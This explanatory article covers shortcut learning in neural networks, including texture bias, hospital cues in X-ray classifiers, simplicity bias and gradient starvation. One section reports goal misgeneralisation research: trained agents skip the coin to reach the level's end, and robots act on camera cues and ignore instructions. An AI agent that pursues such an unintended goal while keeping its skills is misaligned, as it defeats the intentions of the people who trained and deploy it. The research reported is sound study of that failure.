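# Familiarity and understanding in neural networks: shortcut learning and failure out of distribution

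## What shortcuts and out-of-distribution failures are

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system relies on a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in its training examples, and then fails when the cue no longer goes with that answer. A decision rule that relies on such a cue is called a shortcut. Most research on the subject concerns neural networks, programs that compute an output from an input through layers of simple arithmetic. Training produces a network's decision rule by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, to fit the examples, and several rules may fit the same examples equally well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures previously studied under separate names result from shortcut learning. One of their examples is a network that classifies cows well when they stand on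 grass but fails when they stand elsewhere.

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when their source differs in some stated way. An OOD failure is a marked drop in accuracy on OOD data. Shortcuts are a common cause, but even a network that relies only on the right features can fail when images are heavily blurred.

### Training, testing and the random split

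A network can be trained to tell water birds from land birds using 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, half of each kind. The usual workflow, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad) describes it, begins with a random split, say 800 pictures for training and 200 held back. The engineers choose an architecture, which is the layout of the network's layers, and start from random parameters. For each training picture, the network computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, and a difference of about 2.9 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 95%.

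A loss function measures how far these probabilities lie from the labels. The most common one for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class, so a probability of 95% on the right class costs about 0.05 and a probability of 5% costs about 3. An optimiser then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many times over. Training therefore pushes down the average

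R(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, f the network, L the loss and n the number of training pictures. Only outputs and labels enter this formula. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, whichever part of the picture each of them used.

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training pictures, but its score then falls on the held-back pictures because memorisation doesn't help with new ones. A network that relies on a cue found throughout the collection can still score well on them. Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of the 1,000 pictures, with water behind water birds and woodland behind land birds. If 200 pictures are held back at random, about 190 of them will match, the same 95% as in the other 800. Reshuffling doesn't help, because any random split gives both parts roughly the same share of matching pictures.

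Teney and colleagues call this situation underspecification, meaning that several models can fit the data with the same in-distribution accuracy but behave differently on other data. They trained three models to answer questions about images. The models gave identical answers on most of the data, although they relied on different parts of the images. Teney and colleagues conclude that in-distribution accuracy cannot show which model will stay accurate OOD without an added assumption from outside the data.

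### What a background-only rule scores

The background in the bird pictures is a spurious cue, meaning that it accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The bird's shape does determine the answer, so it is a core cue. The 50 pictures in which the background suggests the wrong type of bird form the minority group.

A rule that uses the background alone is right exactly as often as the background matches the bird. The same rule scores 95% on pictures like those in the collection and 50%, the same as guessing, on a balanced set where half the water birds and half the land birds have the "wrong" background. It scores 0% if the backgrounds are fully reversed.

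The 95% is an average over two very unequal groups, since the rule gets all 950 matching pictures right and all 50 others wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst, which is usually a minority group. Here it is 0%. Compare a shape-based rule that is right 90% of the time whatever the background, because some birds are small or half hidden. Its worst-group accuracy is 90%, yet it trails the background rule by five points on an ordinary random test, and an engineer who keeps the model with the higher score will keep the shortcut. (Training also has leanings of its own, towards whichever cue is easier to learn.)

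### Three kinds of change in the data

Statisticians distinguish changes in data by what stays fixed. Write x for the input, y for the answer and P for probability.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct answer for a given input, P(y|x), does not. Photographs taken at dusk are an example. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, but each class looks the same as before. For example, photographs from a coastal reserve may show nine water birds for every land bird. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers, P(y|x), changes. If ornithologists moved a species from one category to the other, the same photograph would need a different label.

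The background rule performs differently under each shift. At the coastal reserve it still scores 95%, provided that 95% of each type still has its usual background, so a test that changed only the frequency of the answers would not expose the shortcut. Rearranging the backgrounds does expose it. This is a covariate shift for the picture as a whole, because the bird remains visible and the correct label for each picture has not changed. But the chance that a picture with water in it shows a water bird drops from 95% to 50%, and the rule depends entirely on that link between background and bird.

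*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions, applies the same design. The in-distribution tests keep the pairings of task and visual cue from training, and the OOD tests pair each task with a different task's cue. The paper also reports a shortcut rate, the percentage of OOD trials in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training instead of the task in the instruction. This rate is more informative than accuracy alone, because a robot that completes neither task may have failed for a reason unrelated to the cue.

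### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues built a small dataset to show that several rules can fit the same pictures. Each picture contains a white star or a white moon. In the training data, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. Location, size or shape alone is enough to sort the training pictures, but people normally go by shape.

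The taxonomy starts with all possible decision rules and narrows them down. Most rules do not work at all. For example, "star if the picture contains a white pixel" labels every picture a star. The training solutions are the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fail on new pictures from the same source. Those that also work on such pictures are the i.i.d. test solutions, where i.i.d. means "independent and identically distributed", or drawn separately from one source. This set includes both shortcuts and the innermost set, the intended solution, which still works when location or size changes.

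| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Locations randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | half right | half right | half right | half right |
| Memorised list of pictures | all right | about half | about half | about half |
| Location | all right | all right | about half | all right |
| Number of white pixels | all right | all right | all right | about half |
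| Shape | all right | all right | all right | all right |

The entries follow from the rules, assuming that stars and moons are equally common and that guesses are used where a rule gives no answer. Geirhos and colleagues trained an actual network with three fully connected layers on the pictures, and it learned to classify them by location. It did very well on new pictures with the usual layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted category. The result is specific to the architecture. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have learned this shortcut.

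Nothing in the training pictures shows that a network should classify by shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations. For example, Teney and colleagues say that shape should take priority over colour and texture for birds in street scenes, while the opposite would be sensible for traffic signs or for outlining tissue in medical images. So a rule is a shortcut only relative to a task that someone has in mind, and an OOD test needs a right answer as well as a change in the data. A network trained to classify photographs cannot meaningfully fail on white noise, because white noise has no correct label.

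Formal definitions vary partly because what counts as a shortcut depends on what was intended. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified definition. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) ask whether it would still make sense to call a very large model's statistical correlations "spurious", or its solutions "shortcuts", if those correlations came to do everything that human understanding does. On the test-based definition it would not, because a correlation that keeps giving right answers under every change that matters for the task is not a shortcut, even if it is unlike human reasoning. But it is hard to know whether one has tried all the changes that matter.

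### Familiarity and understanding

An input is familiar to the extent that it resembles the training data or shares frequent patterns with it. Its parts can be more familiar than the whole, as with a duck in a wood, where both things are familiar but the combination is not. Familiarity can also mean a feeling, and philosophers have long been wary of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Carl Hempel left understanding out of his theory of scientific explanation partly because people of his day tied it to a feeling of familiarity, which a bad explanation can produce as easily as a good one. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling from understanding itself and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

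Apart from the feeling, understanding is largely an ability. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. This suggests a testable definition, in which a system understands a task, in this sense, if it uses a rule that still gives right answers when the inputs are no longer familiar. The shape rule for birds meets this standard when the backgrounds are unfamiliar, but the background rule does not.

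Some philosophers think understanding requires more than competence. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) treats competence as a matter of behaviour and understanding as a matter of how a mind is organised. On this view, to understand a domain is to have a mental model that preserves its relational structure. Opponents include Robert Brandom, who equates understanding with practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus, who holds that competence is what matters. Queloz and Beckmann reply that two agents with identical records can still differ in what they would do with a new case, so success under routine conditions is weak evidence of understanding. Other writers require the ability to state one's reasons, or bodily experience. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a camp that denies understanding to any system trained only on text, on the grounds that knowing what a tickle is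 means connecting the word to a sensation. They also cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

OOD tests cannot settle that dispute, but they provide evidence that several of the parties would accept. Queloz and Beckmann themselves list success on novel and counterfactual cases among the signs of understanding. They also list errors that follow a pattern, but this sign needs more care. The background rule produces such a pattern, since it misclassifies every duck in a wood and none on a pond. Regular errors are therefore evidence that a network follows a rule, but that rule may be about the scenery instead of the animal.

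### Competence, performance and confidence

A test result shows a system's performance, which is how well it does on one test under that test's conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence, without reference to human knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They stress that performance and competence can each occur without the other. For example, a student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a competent student who panics can perform badly.

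Geirhos and colleagues give an example of shortcut learning in rats, which they cite from a personal communication, so it is more an illustration than a finding. The rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, but the apparent skill disappeared when experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. Millière and Rathkopf object to applying caution only to successes, because failures can mislead as well. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires but still assign the higher probability to the correct completion.

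A model's confidence in an answer can be wrong whether or not the answer is right. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the background rule gives every answer 95% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the original bird pictures but badly overconfident on the balanced set, where it is right half the time. Selective prediction, the practice of answering only when confidence passes a threshold, would not help, because with a threshold of 90% the rule would still answer for every picture in both sets.

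Suppose a network classifies a duck in a wood as a "land bird" with 95% confidence. The training data contain cures such as background and shape, and training turns some of these cues into features, which are patterns in the network's internal activations. Researchers can look for features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The network may use only some of the features it has learned, so it can represent the bird's shape but still answer based on the background. The features it uses determine the logits. The highest logit gives the answer, and the gap between the logits gives the confidence.

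## Which cues image classifiers and trained agents turn out to use

To find out which cue a trained network relies on, researchers separate cues that normally occur together and check which one its answer matches. They also have to rule out that any drop in accuracy occurs because the altered inputs are harder to recognise.

### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

Robert Geirhos and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). CNNs are convolutional neural networks, and ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs on which most image classifiers of the time trained. The experimenters used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface texture of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks then assigned 1,280 of these cue-conflict images to 16 categories.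 The instructions to the human volunteers favoured neither shape nor texture, and told them only to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure.

When people chose one of the two categories in the picture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. Among the networks, AlexNet chose the shape 43% of the time, GoogLeNet 31%, ResNet-50 22% and VGG-16 17%.

The experimenters built these images only from object and texture pictures that all four networks had already classified correctly, so the networks could recognise both the objects and the textures. The answers also suggest that the repainted pictures did not simply confuse the networks, because a confused network would have spread its answers over all 16 categories instead of favouring the one that matched the texture. But the percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue, so they measure preference rather than accuracy,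 and "elephant" is not strictly an error for a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin.

A network's preference between cues needs to be treated separately from its accuracy. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes a similar, more recent test with 120,000 images of computer-modelled objects, given new textures and viewed from many angles. In the version where only the outer contour conveyed the shape, five top-performing networks named the object by its shape in 35% of trials and by its texture in 27%. About 44% of the answers that matched either cue matched the texture, so the networks leaned slightly towards shape. But in about 38% of trials they identified neither.

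People identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The comparison with networks isn't exact, because the experimenters told people which cue to use but measured the probabilities the networks gave to both categories. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* points out that even if every texture answer from the networks counted as a success, their total would be about 61%, still well below the 87% people achieved by shape alone.

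The dispute over shape and texture is still open. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the company BrainChip, Kayyam (2026) calls the literature "split and unresolved" but attributes texture bias to the architecture. Kayyam argues that convolutional networks that pass information only forwards will keep this bias however much data they receive. Others look to larger models and datasets for a remedy.

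### Outlines that people recognise and networks do not

Early tests suggested that networks that rely mainly on texture cannot use shape even when no other cue is available. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review, describes experiments in which AlexNet and VGG-19 did poorly on silhouettes, outline drawings and glass figurines. But such pictures differ from ordinary photographs in many ways, so poor accuracy on them does not show that the networks cannot use overall shape.

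Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes, which have no texture, so that the local curves stayed the same but the parts no longer formed the right animal. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of tests from experimental psychology for use on neural networks, includes two versions of these silhouettes. The "fragmented" version splits the silhouette into two adjacent pieces, and the "Frankenstein" version keeps it in one piece with its parts wrongly arranged.

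People did much worse on both versions. The networks did about as well on the Frankenstein animals as on the intact ones, and attempts to train them to use overall shape failed. They seem to have been using short stretches of contour all along, which the alteration left in place. The result is strong evidence for this because, if the networks were merely fragile, an alteration severe enough to impair people's performance should have impaired theirs too.

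A network can classify images fairly well without using an object's overall shape. BagNet examines small patches separately and adds up the evidence, ignoring where each patch lies. It cannot encode an object's shape, but according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* it resembles standard networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-152 in its errors and in the features it responds to. The standard networks' ordinary behaviour is therefore poor evidence that they use shape, though the resemblance doesn't prove that they work the same way inside as BagNet.

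In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people and 1,038 networks pictures from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, with the contours broken into fragments. People can join such fragments into a whole, but the great majority of the networks failed. The human result shows that the fragments contained enough information to identify the object. The experiment doesn't show which cue the networks were missing, because broken line drawings are also unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs.

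Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University distinguished between the possibilities better in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the team showed 240 images from 48 everyday categories to people and to more than 200 networks. Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, without a contour, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but not its usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and all of them did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. Networks trained on images together with text came closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the images disrupted the overall shape or showed it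 alone.

A follow-up experiment filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animals easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" and "chain mail". These answers fit the crosses but not the outlines, so the networks were responding to the crosses. Failures on plain black silhouettes are harder to interpret, because silhouettes have no surface detail and a network may fail simply because it has seen few solid black objects.

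### The same disease at a different hospital

Moving a medical image classifier to another hospital can create a conflict between cues without anyone constructing it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images.

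Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the combined collection, most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would therefore give an AUC of 0.861.

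The network reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from a third source, Indiana University. Other networks in the same study identified the source of an X-ray correctly more than 99.9% of the time, so the images contained enough information to apply the hospital-based rule. This does not prove that the pneumonia classifier used that information, and the Indiana images might just have been harder to read.

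Zech and colleagues tested this by choosing new training sets from the same two institutions. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on held-back images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score on held-back images rose but its score on the Indiana images did not. The Indiana images were the same in both cases, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The difference between the training sets was how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis.

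The COVID-19 pandemic produced an even starker case, because many early collections took their infected and uninfected patients from different sources. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers on two such collections. Their AUC was about 0.99 on held-back images from the same collection, but roughly 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. Since each collection gave excellent results to networks trained on it, neither consisted of unreadable images. (The signs of disease itself could still have been fainter in one of them, because the shortcut would have hidden the difference.)

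DeGrave and colleagues also looked directly for the cues and found that the networks responded to the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right, to the edges of the image and to the position of the patient's shoulders. When the researchers swapped the letters between images of infected and uninfected patients, the networks' scores changed. The swap left the lungs unchanged, so it tested the cue without making the diagnosis harder.

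Checking one suspected cue at a time can miss others. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias*, compare three networks to find where shortcuts lie. One is the network under audit. A second learns to predict the attribute that might serve as a shortcut, and a third learns the original task from data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. For each image, a standard method estimates how much each region contributed to each network's output, and the researchers rank the regions. They then calculate

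ρ = corr(r_audited, r_attribute),

where each r is what remains of a network's ranking after subtracting the part that the balanced network's ranking predicts. A high value means that the audited network emphasises the same regions as the network that detects the attribute, beyond what the task itself would explain.

Achara and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, tissue slides and images of skin lesions, as well as to faces and birds. They found several patterns of shortcut use within a single collection, with different error rates. One average map for the collection would have merged these patterns. Inside the trained networks, they also suppressed activity in the shortcut regions and amplified it in the regions relevant to the task, which generally reduced the differences in performance between groups of images. The method still requires someone to name the suspect attribute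 in advance.

### An agent that runs past its coin

Unlike a classifier, which only has to give a label, a trained agent takes a series of actions, so its behaviour can show separately what it is able to do and what it is heading for. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes those that led to a numerical reward more likely. CoinRun is a simple video game for such agents, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right.

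Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the far right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

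With the coin moved, the agents still avoided enemies and jumped over gaps. An agent that could not read the screen would have fallen into a gap or stopped. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended target. A shortcut can therefore leave an ability intact, and a reward of zero on the altered levels would badly understate what the agent could do.

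In another game from the same study, agents collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When tested with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting more keys than they could use. In both games, the behaviour is stronger evidence that the agents didn't learn the intended goal than it is of what they learned instead. For example, a CoinRun agent that always reaches the end of the level might be responding to the wall there or just moving right.

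### Robots that follow the scene over the instruction

Robots that take instructions in words allow a similar test, because an observer can see which of two tasks the robot attempts. Jasper Gerigk and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested several vision-language-action models, which control such robots, in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. In one simulation, a robot had to pick up a bowl from one of two locations, and each task had its own camera angle during training. In a second simulation, the background was brown when the task was to place a block on the left and white when the task was to place it on the right. A physical robot was trained to move a green cup to the right and a purple cup to the left, and in one condition a blue towel also lay behind the purple cup. The experimenters then swapped the pairings.

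| Model | Cue | Success, trained pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Camera angle (simulated) | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | Camera angle (simulated) | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Camera angle (simulated) | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | Background colour (simulated) | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | Background colour (simulated) | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | Cup colour (physical) | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
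| SmolVLA-V1 | Cup colour and towel (physical) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The simulated figures are averages over three training runs. The physical ones come from a single run, with 40 crossed trials in each condition.

Every camera view and every instruction in the crossed trials had appeared in training, so neither was degraded or unfamiliar by itself. The new combination might still confuse a model, as seems to have happened with SmolVLA, which failed in 90% of the crossed camera trials but never reached for the wrong bowl. π0 failed in all of them, and in 99% it reached for the bowl that matched the camera angle.

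The evidence that the robots kept their skills is weaker than in CoinRun. In the bowl simulation, Gerigk and colleagues counted a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed, so the shortcut rate measures attempts rather than completed tasks.

They also looked inside the models for the moment at which the cue takes over. For a crossed trial x, they compared the model's internal activations h(x) with two averages from the trained pairings, c_task for the pairing with the same instruction and c_cue for the pairing with the same view. The "action margin" is

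m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

where the double bars denote distance. A positive value means that the activations lie closer to those for the misleading view. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, models with a higher margin nearly always had a higher shortcut rate too (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical order).

Blocking image information at individual layers showed that this information pushes the activations towards the cue early in the computation. In SmolVLA, later layers use the instruction to shift them back. In the models most prone to shortcuts, this correction is weak or goes in the wrong direction. Models trained on the same demonstrations behaved quite differently, so the data alone do not determine the outcome. General ability did not predict shortcut use either. The version of SmolVLA built on the image-and-language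 model with the best average benchmark score had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate.

Gerigk and colleagues then added a classifier that predicts the robot's task from the visual activations, and trained the visual part of the model to make the classifier fail. This made the visual cue unreliable while the instruction stayed reliable. For π0 in the bowl simulation, success on crossed trials rose from 0% to 48% and the shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, while success on the trained pairings barely changed. For π0.5, the method worked in only two of three runs. Penalising attention to the image was much less effective, leaving π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%.

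These gains show that the same demonstrations and architecture can produce a robot that follows instructions. But the improved model came from a different training run, so its results do not show that the original π0 could already do so.

### Unintended cues in people and animals

People saw the same problem in animals long before neural networks. In the early 1900s, a horse known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, involuntary movements of the questioner, and that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. The sums were no harder under those conditions, so difficulty couldn't explain the failures. DeGrave and colleagues similarly changed only the suspected cue when they exchanged the letters on X-rays and left the lungs alone.

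People use background cues as well. In *Scene Consistency in Object and Background Perception*, Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter (2004) showed volunteers photographs for 80 milliseconds each. The volunteers named objects less accurately in unlikely settings, such as a priest in a football stadium. Some sensitivity to background is therefore not evidence of a defect specific to artificial networks. A familiar setting can help identify an object seen only briefly. But the volunteers still named most of the misplaced objects correctly, whereas π0 never completed the instructed task when the camera angle was associated with the other task.

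## How training comes to favour the simple cue

When two cues predict the labels equally well, a network can use either and get the same training loss, so the loss doesn't explain why networks so often rely on textures, camera angles and marks on X-rays. Researchers attribute much of this reliance to simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules rather than complex ones. Many of them first saw the bias as a strength, because a network that learns a simple rule is less likely to have memorised the training examples.

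### Data in which every cue is perfect

Simplicity bias is hard to study in photographs because nobody can say exactly how complex a cue such as shape is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) therefore built artificial data from columns of numbers, each serving as one cue. In the simplest column, values lie between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold at zero separates them. In a "slab" column, the two classes occupy alternating stretches of the range, and separating five stretches takes four thresholds. They define a cue's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that cue, which is one for the first column and four for the five-slab column.

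Each example in one of their main datasets had 50 such numbers, one from a simple column and 49 from slab columns. Any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly.

Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on these data and then randomised some of the columns, replacing each example's value with one drawn at random from the whole column. This kept the values realistic but broke their link with the label. When they randomised the simple column, the networks did no better than guessing. When they randomised all 49 slab columns, the networks' answers did not change, and the distribution of their logits stayed almost the same. In another test, a wide network relied on one simple column and ignored 249 slab columns.

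The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple column and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy.

A version with images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and randomising the photographs did not change their accuracy. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

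Simplicity bias can even lower in-distribution accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple column slightly noisy, so that it gave the right answer only 95% of the time, and combined it with seven-slab columns that predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple column was randomised. An extensive search over training settings did not help. The networks scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training examples, so they presumably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs that would have classified them correctly.

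All these data are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same bias explains failures on ordinary photographs. Networks do not always ignore the harder cue completely. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) paired digits with photographs so that each digit only narrowed the label to two possibilities. A 1, for example, appeared with either a car or a cat. On new combinations, the trained network labelled 99.7% of the images containing a 1 as a car or a cat. Of the dogs in that group, it labelled 99% as cats. It had learned enough from the photographs to treat a dog as more like a cat than a car, but it used this only to choose between the two labels that went with the digit.

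### How an easy cue weakens the training signal

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains why a network may stop learning once it has found an easy cue. It discusses a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that follows the arrows picks the best move in every position in the book, so training does not require it to learn chess.

The effect follows from the formula for the loss. With two classes, let the margin m be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. Cross-entropy then takes the form of the logistic loss,

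ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Training changes each weight w in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to

−∂ℓ/∂w = [1 / (1 + e^m)] × ∂m/∂w.

The second factor measures how much an increase in w would raise the margin. The first, 1/(1 + e^m), is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class, and can be thought of as the example's pull on the weights. An untrained network with m = 0 has a pull of 0.5. At m = 2.9, when the network gives the right class a probability of 95%, the pull is about 0.05. At m = 5 it is about 0.007, roughly 75 times weaker than at the start.

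How much a training example changes the network's weights depends on the size of its margin, not on the cue that produced it. If the pond in the background alone gives a picture of a duck a margin of 5, that picture almost stops changing the weights, including those that respond to the duck's shape.

Suppose a very simple model adds two weighted cues, both of which always indicate the right class. The simple cue has a strength of 3 and the core cue a strength of 1, where strength is the change in the margin per unit of weight. Both weights start at zero. The simple cue's weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the margin, so the simple cue supplies nine-tenths of the margin throughout training. When the margin reaches 5, the simple cue contributes 4.5 and the core cue 0.5. With only the core cue, the model would have reached a margin of 2.6 in the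 same time.

Longer training does not help in this example, because the ratio stays at nine to one. If the simple cue later points to the wrong answer, the margin becomes 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and the model gives that answer with 98% confidence.

Pezeshki and colleagues call this effect gradient starvation. They proved that it occurs in very wide networks, whose outputs depend almost linearly on their parameters during training. When two cues differ in strength and learning one affects how the network learns the other, the trained network responds less to the weaker cue if the stronger one is made even stronger. The proof covers only two classes and two cues.

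They also tested the explanation by adding a penalty for large logits to the loss, which keeps the margins from growing so far that the gradient disappears. One test used Colored MNIST, in which networks sort tinted digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test and the penalised one scored 68.4%. Some labels were deliberately wrong, so even a network that read every digit correctly would have scored only 75%.

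On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training pictures. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83% and lowered average accuracy from about 95% to 92%. The Colored MNIST experiment shows that a network can learn the harder cue from the same training data when the margins stay small. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the training settings for that experiment with access to the test conditions, so the result doesn't show that the penalty would work when the shift is unknown.

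### When some examples contradict the shortcut

Unlike the two-cue example, the bird collection has a minority group, the 50 pictures whose background does not match the bird. If the network relied on the background strongly enough to give the 950 matching pictures a margin of 5 and the minority a margin of −5, the matching pictures would have a combined pull of about 6 and the minority about 50. The minority would therefore reduce the weight on the background. Whether it would also lead the network to use the bird's shape depends on how the two cues compete.

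LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed this competition mathematically in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method of adjusting a network's weights after each small batch of examples. Each input in their task is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the answer by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a spurious cue that agrees with the answer in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and disagrees with it in a fraction λ (the minority group). The remaining numbers are noise.

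The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. It trains on fresh examples at every step. At first all examples have equal influence, and the average update to a weight for the third number is proportional to (1 − λ) − λ, which is positive whenever the cue is right more than half the time. The average update for the first number alone is zero, because that number agrees with the answer half the time.

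Training begins with a very short phase in which the signs of each unit's weights line up so that the third number pushes the output towards the matching answer. In the next phase, the weights on the third number grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule also grow, but their head start is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network copies the third number on almost every input.

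The last phase takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins, so they contribute less and less to the gradient, and the weights for the XOR rule almost stop growing. The weights on the third number also grow more slowly, but they do not shrink.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, the trained network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where C is a positive constant. Accuracy therefore approaches 100% on the majority group and zero on the minority group, even though the network is trained on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the third number were uninformative.

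The theorem assumes a nearly perfect spurious cue. The minority fraction λ has to be much smaller than 1/log d, so it shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. Only the analysis of the last phase needs this assumption. With a fixed minority, such as the 5% in the bird collection, the weights on the spurious cue can grow only so far. If the network uses that cue alone and gives majority examples a margin of γ and minority examples a margin of −γ, the weights stop growing when the two groups pull equally hard:

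(1 − λ) / (1 + e^γ) = λ / (1 + e^(−γ)), so γ = log((1 − λ)/λ).

For a 5% minority, γ is about 2.9, which gives the 95% confidence at which the background rule is calibrated.

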